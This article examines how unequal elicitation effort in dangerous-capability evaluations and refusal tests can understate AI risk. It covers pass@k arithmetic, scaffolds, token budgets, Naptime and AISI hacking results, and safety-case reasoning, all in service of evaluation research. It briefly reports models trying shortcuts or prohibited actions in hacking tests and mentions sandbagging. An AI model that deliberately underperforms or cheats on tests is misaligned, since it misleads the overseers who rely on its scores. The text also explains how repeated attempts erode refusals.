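# Unequal Elicitation Effort in Dangerous-Capability Evaluations and Refusal Tests

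## What do capability evaluations and refusal tests measure, and what is elicitation?

Companies that build large AI models test them before release, and governments and outside researchers often do too. Decisions about whether a model is safe enough to release rely heavily on two kinds of test. A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model can perform, or help with, tasks that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. A refusal test measures how often the model declines requests for harmful help. Developers usually publish the results of both in a system card, a document released with a new model.

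The results of capability evaluations and refusal tests both depend on how hard the tester tries. A model that fails a hacking task with a bare prompt may pass it with better tools and more time, and a model that declines a request once may answer it on a later attempt. Researchers call the work of finding out how well a trained model can perform elicitation. The question is whether testers put in less effort where more effort would reveal danger. They could do this in both tests at once, by using weak tools in the capability test and easy requests in the refusal test. "Favourable prompts" here means prompts that make the model look safe, either because they leave it looking weak in a capability test or because they make requests it readily declines in a refusal test.

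### A hacking exercise, step by step

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual steps of a capability evaluation. Evaluators work out how a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks for the harmful act, and try to get the model to do them. If the model succeeds, that triggers some action, such as holding back the release.

In cybersecurity, the common proxy is a capture-the-flag exercise, a type of puzzle that human security teams solve in competitions. A deliberately vulnerable system contains a secret string, the flag, and reading it shows that the solver has broken in. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 such exercises and provides a way for language models to attempt them. In one, the model must get past a login page that uses one-time passwords. It receives the goal, the server's address, and copies of the site's source files with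 a dummy in place of the real flag. It works inside a container, a sealed-off environment, running Kali Linux, an operating system that includes security tools.

A language model only produces text, so it needs software, called a scaffold, to act on anything. The scaffold gives the model tools, memory and a loop for working through a long task. In each turn of the Cybench loop, the model reads its memory and writes a response containing a command, the framework runs the command in the container, and the output goes into memory for the next turn. In a successful run on the login exercise, the model reads the files, identifies a password that the programmers left in the code and a flaw in the one-time check, and uses both against the real server. The model submits the string it has found as the flag, and a program compares it with the right answer and awards 1 or 0. A run that reaches the maximum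 number of turns without the flag scores 0.

Testers choose all of these settings. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a comparison of security agents, used 39 Cybench challenges, gave the agents a command line and Python, allowed three submissions per challenge, and averaged three independent runs. In April 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that it had used its own, harder exercises with a token budget of up to 50 million tokens per run. A token is a word or part of one, and the token budget is the most a model can use. Anthropic's model Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. In Cybench's original 2024 results, the best models, working without hints, solved only exercises that human teams had solved within 11 minutes.

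### A list of harmful requests

A refusal test is simpler to run. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, describes one. The two are the same model in different configurations. Fable is for the general public, and Mythos has looser safeguards for vetted users. The company assembled requests that are harmful or clearly break its usage policy, in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Each request goes to the model as a single message, and a grader decides whether the answer helped with the harm. The model gave no such help on 94.67% of requests through the programming interface that software developers use, and on 99.53% through the consumer site claude.ai, where standing instructions on safety precede every conversation. That is about one harmful answer in 19 requests through the programming interface and one in 213 on claude.ai.

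A model that declined everything would get a perfect score, so Anthropic also tested its model on sensitive but legitimate requests. The model declined none of them through the API and 0.34% of them on claude.ai.

The results of a refusal test depend heavily on what the grader counts as a refusal. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), which compares refusals in English and Somali, sorts answers into refused, complied and unclear. A safety warning followed by real instructions counts as complied. An answer that declines and then offers general principles counts as complied only if the principles are concrete enough to advance the request. Another language model does the sorting, but it declined to do so in 34 of 800 cases, which a human labelled instead. Anthropic describes its own grading as deliberately strict. Many of the answers it flagged discouraged drug use but still gave procedural detail.

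When testers try to get past a model's refusals, they usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. This rate means little unless they also report how many attempts they made.

### The forms of elicitation

The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes elicitation as unlocking or enhancing a model's latent abilities after training. Prompting takes the least effort: the tester asks the model to plan, or to break the task into parts. Testers can also give the model tools, such as a command line or internet access, and build scaffolds around it. Elaborate scaffolds can have several copies of the model criticise one another's work. According to the institute, research has found that the gains from such techniques are comparable to those from a five- to twentyfold increase in the computing power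 used for training.

Sometimes a small change in elicitation is enough to raise a model's score. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.1 with a limit of 300 turns on ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The model captured 11.80 of 16 possible flags on average without any prompting to continue, and 12.61 when the software sent it a message to keep trying each time it stopped early.

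Testers can also spend more computing power on each run, through a larger token budget or a longer time limit. Or they can let the model try again. The standard measure for repeated attempts is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds at a task one time in ten has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The 65% figure is the relevant one when an attacker can tell a success from a failure and try again, as is usually the case in hacking. Otherwise, the 10% figure is more relevant.

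The most invasive form of elicitation is fine-tuning, or training the model further, for example on examples of the task. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), lists it alongside optimised prompts, multi-agent set-ups and tools. The framework ties the elicitation effort to a threat actor, the kind of person or group whose misuse the test is meant to model, with stated skill, money, time and access. A test that is thorough enough to model a teenager with an ordinary account may be far too light to model a state intelligence service.

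Under-elicitation is testing a model with so little elicitation effort that it scores below what the relevant users could achieve with it. The elicitation gap is the difference between the measured score and the score reachable with a specified larger effort. Evaluators have to specify the larger effort because nobody knows a model's true maximum score.

### Being able and being willing

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, and a refusal test measures what it will do. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) makes the same distinction between capabilities and propensities, and treats both as necessary for judging risk. However, a refusal during a capability evaluation looks just like a failure.

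Independent testers encountered this with Claude Fable 5, which hands many requests in sensitive fields to an older model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* recounts that the testing company Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included the older model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Vals AI also found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Anyone who read the second set as a measure of biological knowledge would conclude that the model had almost none.

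To keep refusals from lowering capability scores, developers test a helpful-only model, a version trained to follow instructions without refusing. Anthropic did this in several of its biological and chemical tests for Mythos 5.1, using an earlier helpful-only version that still occasionally refused. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test, may not be visible in the record the way an open refusal is.

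Safeguards are all the measures meant to stop misuse, including trained refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, account monitoring and bans. Testing without them is called pre-mitigation testing and testing with them post-mitigation testing, but a test can also include only some safeguards. Anthropic ran its hacking tests on the finished Mythos 5.1 with safeguards off, which differs from testing a helpful-only version. Its refusal test left out the filters that protect the public product, so the 94.67% result measures the model's trained behaviour, not what a Fable customer would encounter.

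Some evaluations report both a capability result and a refusal result. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 describes a test of covert influence campaigns in which the helpful-only version fell well short of running an operation by itself, while the fully trained model refused. The two results are reassuring for separate reasons, limited capability and refusal, and a later model could keep one without the other.

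Neither measurement can replace the other. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 commercial models on their knowledge of hazardous chemistry and biology, how well they resisted repeated pressure, and how usable their harmful answers were. Models with comparable knowledge differed markedly in resistance. Jin and colleagues argue that knowledge alone overstates the risk, since a model may know something and still decline to share it. A high refusal rate understates the risk, because the few harmful answers that get through may be serious.

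### What a success proves and what a failure leaves open

A model that completes a task has shown that it can do it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can therefore establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities, but not an upper bound, because no principled method exists for telling whether the tester has elicited the model's best performance. In their main example, which is old but still the clearest, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a class of memory errors on a test called CyberSecEval 2. A project called Naptime then put the same model in a new scaffold, where it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. The 5% figure was accurate for the original set-up but a very poor estimate of what the model could do.

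*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim that leaves out how the tester elicited the performance is really a claim about a testing configuration. The AI Security Institute took care to qualify its results for Mythos Preview. The model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts, and its progress was still rising with token use at the 100-million-token limit. It failed a second simulation, aimed at industrial equipment, but the institute warned that this did not necessarily show that the model lacked the skills to attack such equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office-network part. A newer version of Claude Mythos later completed all of the institute's simulations, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, but that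 result does not show what the April preview could have done with more tokens.

Successes need checking too. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in another of the institute's studies tried shortcuts or prohibited actions in hacking tests. A model that obtains a flag by a shortcut has shown some ability, but perhaps not the one the exercise was supposed to measure. Success on the institute's simulated networks, which had no active defenders, also doesn't automatically carry over to real ones.

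A failed attempt to elicit a dangerous capability is still useful evidence about misuse, because the evaluator only has to do better than the attacker, not find the model's true ceiling. If a skilled team with a helpful-only model and fine-tuning cannot get a result, an amateur with an ordinary account probably cannot either. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle, but think it extremely likely that current evaluations miss important threats or under-elicit. The argument also does not apply to a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no human tester had elicited.

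The same logic holds for refusal tests. One harmful answer proves that a weakness exists, but a model that refuses every prompt tested may still have one. Too little elicitation effort therefore makes both kinds of test underestimate danger.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) works through the arithmetic that partly determines how much a clean result shows. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to each request with probability p, independently. The chance of no harmful answers in n requests is (1 − p)^n. With 520 requests, the size of one widely used list, this chance falls to 5% when p is 0.57%. A perfect score is therefore still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with one harmful answer in every 174 requests. A model with a true rate of one in a thousand would get a perfect score 59% of the time. At a true rate of one in a hundred, this falls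 to 0.5%, which is why Kaur rejects the view that such tests are close to worthless. They are good at ruling out common failures but not rare ones, which may be what matters for catastrophic harms.

Even that bound is too optimistic. Requests written from the same template tend to succeed or fail together, so 520 of them provide less information than 520 independent ones. More importantly, the bound applies only to the kinds of requests on the list. Kaur points out that a harm rate depends on the tester's procedure, the scoring rule and the threat actor being considered, as well as the model. *The Singapore Consensus* mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions in response to one unusual form of request, a weakness discovered only after release. Testing more ordinary requests would probably not have revealed it.

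## How can unequal effort distort a safety conclusion?

Too little elicitation effort makes a model look safer in either test, but how much that matters depends on the developer's argument for releasing the model. For any given kind of misuse, the developer can usually argue either that the model is not capable enough to cause severe harm or that it is capable but its safeguards will hold.

### Two arguments for release

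*Safety Cases* (2024) calls these arguments inability and control. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

An inability argument must hold in any setting the model could realistically be in, including an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power. To make the argument, a red team, a group of people who play the attacker, designs proxy tasks on the assumption that nothing restricts the model, and shows that the model fails them even after fine-tuning. Because the argument assumes the restrictions are already gone, it is equally strong whether the model refuses every harmful request or none. Its strength depends on how hard the team tried to get the model to pass the proxy tasks, and on whether the team is at least as good at this as real attackers.

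A control argument takes the model's capability as given, so it depends mainly on how hard testers tried to get past the safeguards. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly uses capability evaluations to establish whether a model needs safeguards and red teaming to establish whether they are sufficient.

The effort put into capability tests still matters somewhat to a control argument. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) sets out the full argument that a hypothetical developer might make. The developer first uses capability tests to estimate how much harm the model would cause without safeguards, then calculates how far the safeguards reduce it. If the capability tests were too weak, the first estimate is too low, and so is the estimate of the remaining risk, however thoroughly the red team attacked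 the safeguards.

A refusal is evidence about what a model will do, not what it can do, and the two are easy to confuse. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) uses refusal training as one example of support for the claim that a model is incapable of serious harm, however anyone modifies it. The Google DeepMind paper points out that anyone with privileged access to a model can easily remove its safeguards by fine-tuning, so refusals cannot support a claim about every possible modification.

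### How a low capability score lightens the safeguard test

The capability result often determines how much anyone demands of the safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, staff run automated capability tests on each new frontier model and send the results to an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group. If the scores stay below marks OpenAI chose in advance, the committee may conclude that the model is under the threshold and "recommend no further action". If the model is over the threshold, OpenAI must put safeguards in place, assess how well they work and write up the evidence before release.

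Under-elicitation at this stage therefore produces a wrong capability score and may also lead the developer to go without strong safeguards. The developer then has little reason to attack the safeguards it does have, so it loses a second chance to catch the mistake. A red team that got past them might have noticed how useful the model's answers were.

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if it had crossed a threshold and the stronger safeguards were in place. The July 2026 version recommends a stronger case for the safeguards as capabilities increase. If a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, its developer should make a strong case that users cannot reliably get around the safeguards.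 If a model could replace the rare experts needed to design novel weapons, that case should hold even against well-resourced teams. These recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them unconditionally. Under them, the capability result also determines how strong an attacker the safeguard test must represent, so if testers place a model one step too low, they will test its safeguards against too weak an attacker.

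A low score caused by weak elicitation does not always lead to weak safeguards. OpenAI's committee weighs other evidence too and can order deeper testing, and the company says it will start work on safeguards once a model looks likely to cross a threshold. It also treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do. Many safeguards carry over from earlier models, so a model with a low score may inherit good ones. The Google DeepMind paper also describes safety buffers, where a model fails the test some months, or some amount of computing power, before it would reach the real threshold. These buffers are meant to give the developer time to prepare, though, and they make up for under-elicitation only if they are larger than the elicitation gap. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August it was rewriting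 its framework because its models were approaching or reaching the most serious thresholds.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on models' inability to cause serious harm, and that developers would have to switch to other arguments once their models crossed capability thresholds. OpenAI has now made that switch in cybersecurity. It announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra had met the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI released it two days later with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened protections. More capability testing could not have shown that Astra lacked dangerous hacking skills, so the case for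 release depends on the protections, and therefore on how hard testers tried to break them.

### Scores as points on a curve

A published score is one point on a curve that rises with effort. Clymer and colleagues build their safety case from such curves. One kind, produced by each red team member, plots the number of harmful requests fulfilled against the time spent evading safeguards. Another plots an attacker's chance of causing the harm against the time invested in the whole project. Two models can have the same score at low effort and very different scores at higher effort. A single point also doesn't show whether the curve is about to flatten or is still rising when the budget runs out, as it was in the AI Security Institute's results for Mythos Preview.

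When the extra effort consists of trying again, the curve is the pass@k formula for k independent attempts, each with probability p of success:

1 − (1 − p)^k

The formula also applies to refusal tests, where a "success" is a harmful answer. Suppose a model answers a harmful request 2% of the time. The chance of getting at least one answer is 18% in 10 attempts, 64% in 50, and 95% in 150. This chance rises fastest over the first few attempts, and a tester who tries each request once stops after the first.

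### An invented example

To see how the two kinds of effort combine, treat one misuse attempt as two hurdles. The attacker has to get an answer from the model, and then has to succeed with it:

P(misuse succeeds) = P(getting an answer) × P(success given an answer)

In this invented example, a tester making little effort sends each harmful request once and gets an answer 2% of the time. In a separate capability test with a small token budget, the model's help leads to success 5% of the time. The estimated risk per misuse attempt is 2% × 5% = 0.1%.

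Suppose a determined attacker can make 50 independent attempts, which gives a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. Suppose also that a larger token budget raises the chance of success, given an answer, to 30%. The risk is then 64% × 30% ≈ 19%.

A tester who improves only one of the tests will miss most of this. Raising only the capability effort gives an estimated risk of 2% × 30% = 0.6%, and raising only the refusal effort gives 64% × 5% = 3.2%. If the developer had decided in advance not to release a model with a risk above 5%, the model would pass on three of the four estimates and fail only on the one that matches the attacker's effort on both tests.

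The combined estimate was too low by a factor of about 190 because the errors in the two tests multiply. The refusal test's estimate was too low by a factor of 32, and the capability test's by a factor of 6. Refusal effort matters more here because of the numbers chosen. Since a probability cannot exceed 100%, a lower, more reassuring estimate can be wrong by a larger factor. An estimate of 2% can be at most 50 times too low, while one of 50% can be at most twice too low.

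### Where the model breaks

The most questionable assumption is that every request has the same 2% chance of an answer. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to each prompt separately, with its own probability, then averages the results. This can change the estimate substantially. Suppose the model always answers the same 2% of requests and never answers the rest. The figure is 2% after one attempt at each request and still 2% after 50. In an intermediate case, one request in ten has a 20% chance of an answer and the other nine have none. The figure is again 2% after one attempt, but rises to 10% after 50.

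For a given average chance of an answer, variation between requests can only lower the share answered at least once, so 64% is the highest share to expect from 50 independent attempts. A tester who sends each request once cannot tell which of these situations applies, but sending each request twice would help. If the model always answers the same 2% of requests, the two rounds will match exactly, whereas if every request has a 2% chance, the model will answer both times for only about one request in 2,500.

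The benefit of making a very large number of attempts depends on the hardest requests. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains why average success tends to climb slowly even though the chance of repeated failure on any one problem shrinks exponentially. A benchmark contains many problems with a success rate close to zero, and these determine how fast the average rises once the model has solved the easy ones. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) shows that, under mild assumptions, the share of problems still unsolved after a large number of attempts k falls in proportion to k^(−α), where α depends on how many near-impossible problems there are. If α is 0.5, halving the unsolved share takes four times as many attempts.

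Extrapolating from a small test is risky. Kazdan and colleagues compared methods that use 100 or fewer samples per problem to predict success over as many as 1,000 attempts, and checked the predictions against 10,000 real samples per problem. Modelling the spread of success probabilities directly worked better than the usual method of fitting a straight line on logarithmic scales, which did poorly. They also recommend spending more of the sampling budget on the hardest problems.

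The 64% figure also depends on the attempts being independent, and the true figure could be higher or lower if they aren't. Kazdan and colleagues exclude attackers who learn from earlier failures and adapt, and such attackers could do better than 64%. But sending 50 harmful requests from one account may well get it banned. A novice may also be unable to tell correct laboratory instructions from wrong ones, and so not know when to stop trying.

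The 30% figure should be the chance of success given an answer that the attacker extracted from a protected model, but testers usually measure capability on a helpful-only model. If attacks degrade the answers, or if the requests that get through are the less useful ones, the overall risk is lower. For example, if the chance of success with an extracted answer were only 15%, the overall risk would be about 10% instead of 19%. Clymer and colleagues allow for this by grading each extracted answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the unprotected model's answer. More tokens and attempts will not correct a capability test that measured the wrong thing. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, gives the example of a model that can find errors planted in published laboratory protocols, which is not direct evidence that it could help someone work out why a real experiment had failed.

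The 19% figure also assumes that the attacker has enough money and time for both the 50 attempts and the larger token budget. Suppose the attacker has enough for only one of them, or for half of each, and that half the extra tokens would raise the chance of success to 20%. Splitting the resources gives 25 attempts, a 40% chance of an answer and an overall risk of 8%. That is higher than the risk from putting everything into attempts (3.2%) or tokens (0.6%), but well below 19%. Multiplying the results of two tests that each used all the attacker's resources would therefore overstate the risk.

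Clymer and colleagues account for the shared budget by measuring everything in time. In their model, safeguards increase how long an attacker takes but don't change what the attacker can eventually achieve. To use invented numbers again, suppose a project needs 40 answers and would take four weeks with an unprotected model. If evading the safeguards takes another six weeks, the attacker reaches the same chance of success after ten weeks. The safeguards work to the extent that attackers give up before then. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

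Refusals that look weak against a single question can be a serious obstacle to a project that needs many answers, but only if the attacker is not persistent. Suppose a project needs five separate answers, and each attempt at an answer has an independent 2% chance of success. The chance of getting all five is about three in a billion with one attempt at each answer, and about 10% with 50 attempts at each. Clymer and colleagues accept that their kind of safety case is hard to make for harms that take only a few requests.

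Finally, one person may find a bypass that works on almost any request and share it, so that others can use it with almost no effort. Or someone may steal the model and remove its refusals. In either case, the chance of getting an answer is close to 100%, and the risk in the example rises to about 30%, the capability figure alone. Theft also weakens the inability argument, because it gives attackers the fine-tuning access that Barnett and Thiergart count among the evaluators' advantages.

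### The four combinations

Whether an estimate is too low or too high depends on what the attacker can do. The table compares the four estimates from the invented example against a determined attacker, who can match the higher effort in both tests, and a casual attacker, who asks once and uses the smaller token budget.

| Capability effort | Refusal effort | Estimated risk | Against a determined attacker (true risk 19%) | Against a casual attacker (true risk 0.1%) |
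|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 0.1% | About 190 times too low | Correct |
| High | Low | 0.6% | About 32 times too low | 6 times too high |
| Low | High | 3.2% | 6 times too low | About 32 times too high |
| High | High | 19% | Correct | About 190 times too high |

If both tests use little elicitation effort, a developer facing determined attackers is likely to accept a false inability argument. When someone discovers the mistake, the developer will have no good evidence about its safeguards.

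If a developer puts high effort into capability evaluations but low effort into refusal tests, it learns that the model is dangerous and gives up the inability argument, but then trusts safeguards that will fail. Outsiders may find this hard to notice, because they could easily assume from the careful capability work that the refusal test was careful too.

If a developer puts little effort into eliciting dangerous capabilities but a lot into testing refusals, it knows that persistent users will get harmful answers but believes that those answers are not much use. It may therefore leave weaknesses in its safeguards that it would otherwise fix. This combination should be fairly rare when a low capability score removes the reason to test safeguards hard.

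High effort in both tests correctly estimates the risk from determined attackers but greatly overestimates the risk from casual ones. Overestimates can lead to unnecessary safeguards that slow down a release and get in the way of legitimate users. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf". The Google DeepMind paper considers requiring evaluators to always put in more effort than the attacker would, but judges this probably too conservative and a poor use of effort. OpenAI's framework instead adjusts the effort to the access that attackers will have. For example, the tests include fine-tuning if the company plans to release the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

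Too much effort in one test doesn't reliably make up for too little in the other. In the example, an attacker who is persistent but has poor tools poses a true risk of 3.2%. A tester who uses the larger token budget but sends each harmful request only once will overestimate what this attacker can do with an answer, but still estimate the risk at 0.6%, about a fifth of its true value.

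## How much do scaffolds, tools and compute change a capability score?

In the invented example, a larger token budget raised a model's chance of success from 5% to 30%. In real tests, the effect of extra elicitation effort has ranged from no change in score to a twentyfold change. The size of the change depends mostly on how restrictive the original set-up was and whether the model can check its own work as it goes.

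### How a scaffold works

ReAct, a common scaffold, is the same kind of loop as Cybench's. The AI Security Institute (AISI) includes a version in Inspect, its open-source software for running evaluations. According to AISI's *ReAct Agent*, the loop runs until the model calls a tool to submit its answer. If the model stops using its tools before then, the software prompts it to continue or submit. By default the model gets one attempt, but the tester can let it try again after a wrong answer.

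AISI's *Agent Basics* gives a short example for hacking exercises. The instructions tell the model that it is playing capture the flag on a standard Linux machine and ask it to reason before it acts. Each command-line or Python call can run for up to 180 seconds, and the model can submit up to three answers and exchange up to 30 messages with the software. A model may fail only because it needs more time or messages than these limits allow.

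Long runs are also limited by the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, because every command and result adds to the history it has to reread. Scaffolds for long tasks therefore use compaction, which shortens the history before it fills the window. In one method, a model writes a summary that replaces the earlier turns. AISI's *Compaction* also lists methods that edit the history or use the developer's own built-in compaction. By default, Inspect starts compacting when the window is 90% full. A summary may leave out a detail that matters later, but a run that overflowed its window could not continue.

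Token budgets are so large partly because the model rereads its history on every turn, and AISI counts the tokens it reads as well as those it writes. With a history of 100,000 tokens, each turn uses at least 100,000 tokens, so a budget of 50 million allows at most 500 such turns.

### Meta's hacking tests and Project Naptime

The 5% score that Barnett and Thiergart cite comes from *CYBERSECEVAL 2*, a set of security tests that Meta released in April 2024. Some of the tests gave the model a program with a memory flaw and asked for an input that would exploit it. The model received the whole source file and had to reply with only the answer, without writing out any reasoning. A full solution scored 1 and a partial one scored less. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.05 on the buffer overflow tests, in which input that is too long spills into neighbouring memory. Meta's researchers concluded that language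 models had a long way to go and were unlikely to disrupt hacking or defence in their present state.

Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, reran the tests in the Naptime scaffold. They gave the model the tools a human researcher would use: a code browser, a Python interpreter and a debugger for watching the program run. The model could reason at length and take up to 16 steps per attempt, and the software checked its answers automatically. They also ran Meta's original prompt with up to 20 attempts, so their results separate the effect of the tools from the effect of repeated attempts.

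| Average score on the buffer overflow tests | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

The rise from 5% to 100% therefore came from both better tools and repeated attempts, but mostly from the tools. Repeated attempts alone would probably never have reached 100%, because every solution the models found with Meta's prompt was a partial one worth half marks. Glazunov and Brand expected scores with that prompt to level off at around 0.50, however many attempts the models had.

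The weaker models gained much less. GPT-3.5 Turbo did about as well in 20 attempts with the old prompt as it did with Naptime. Glazunov and Brand suggest that a model must be fairly capable to chain tool calls reliably. But part of the problem was that nobody had told the models to look for a memory flaw. When the researchers added that instruction, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

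On a harder set of tests, which asked the model to crash a program, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose to 0.76, from the 0.16 Meta reported. Less of this increase came from elicitation. A more reliable crash detector doubled the model's score on a single attempt with the old prompt, to 0.32, and the tools then added only 0.04. Many of the test programs also had an unintended easy solution, and once the researchers removed it, the score of 0.76 fell to 0.55.

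Glazunov and Brand got a score 20 times Meta's, but they still thought language models needed substantial progress before they would matter to the daily work of security researchers. They objected to Meta's test because one so restrictive might miss a real breakthrough.

### Tools as a substitute for training

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to put such improvements on a common scale. They defined the compute-equivalent gain of a technique as

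gain = C′ / C

where C is the computing power used to train the model, and C′ is the computing power it would have taken to train a model that scores as well without the technique. For example, researchers fine-tuned a small model called Toolformer to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It then beat GPT-3, which had used about 20 times as much training compute, on tests of factual knowledge, arithmetic and dates. On those tests the gain was therefore more than 20.

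This survey by Davidson and colleagues found that most techniques improved performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and some as much as a more than twentyfold increase. It is the source of the claim that elicitation is worth five to twenty times more training compute, though 20 isn't a ceiling. Any fine-tuning involved typically cost less than 1% of the original training, but running the model could become much more expensive. One agent scaffold was worth more than 10 times the training compute on a programming test but cost about 80 times as much to run.

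These figures are rough because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in the individual estimates. A calculator improves little besides a model's arithmetic, whereas more training tends to improve everything the model does. Developers have since built step-by-step reasoning and tool use into models, so adding them today should produce a smaller gain than in 2023.

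*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a later analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that to reach the same score with a tenth of the training compute, a developer needs about 25 times as much compute to run the model. This ratio varies between tasks, and returns eventually flatten out.

Once a model has a reasonable scaffold, a more sophisticated one may add little. METR, a nonprofit, estimates models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given probability, measured by how long a skilled human would need. METR normally uses one of two scaffolds, ReAct or Triframe. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives strategic advice, several others propose actions, and others rate the proposals. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares these scaffolds with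 Claude Code and Codex, coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised for their own models. Claude Opus 4.5 did no better in Claude Code than in ReAct, and GPT-5 did no better in Codex than in Triframe.

Companies design these products to work alongside a person, which may be why they have no advantage in a fully automated test. GPT-5 sometimes ended a run in Codex by offering further help, although the test had no user. METR's earlier experiments with a few other models showed no major improvements either, though its tasks are in software. These results are compatible with Naptime's, because decent tools can greatly raise the score of a model that had none, but more elaborate tools often add much less.

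### Larger budgets in hacking tests

Testers can also keep the same scaffold and let the model work for longer. In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular published *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Each ran some of its private hacking exercises with far higher limits than usual: 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. Both used compaction to keep the long runs going. Models released before November 2025 gained somewhat from the higher limits. Models released that month gained more and could productively use 10 to 50 times the typical budget. On about 8% of AISI's tasks, the models succeeded only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

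In AISI's evaluations, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, or 5.4 points per doubling. If the pattern continued, the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens, and the 5.4 after that another 100 million.

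High token limits can quickly exhaust an evaluator's budget, because a reliable estimate requires many tasks and several attempts at each. An attacker with one target can spend much less. AISI's 50-million-token attempts cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. A capability test that stops at 2 million tokens can therefore understate what even an amateur could do.

AISI says the samples were large enough to show that success rises with the budget but too small to give precise success rates. It also could not fully separate the scaffold's effect from the model's. But newer models gained more than older ones in the same type of scaffold, which suggests that much of the difference lies in the models.

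### Beyond hacking

AISI's July 2026 follow-up, *More compute, more capability*, also covers software engineering, mathematics, academic questions and health. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on two software benchmarks by about 25%. Performance on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level academic questions, improved by about 22% with a budget of up to 5 million tokens.

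*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the technical paper behind these results, reports more mixed findings. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, all in the same ReAct scaffold, and added existing results from two sets of hacking tests. They then estimated how much each benchmark's scores had improved over scores at the budgets that published evaluations typically use.

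| Benchmark | Typical published budget (tokens) | Budget tested (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

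The tiny gains on the software benchmarks are consistent with the 25% figure because McFadyen and colleagues measured them from the top of the typical range, and most of the improvement comes before that. An evaluator who allows 7 million tokens on TerminalBench misses very little of the improvement, while one who allows 1 million may miss a great deal. Readers usually can't tell how many tokens an evaluator allowed, since 42 of the 61 published sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked gave no limit.

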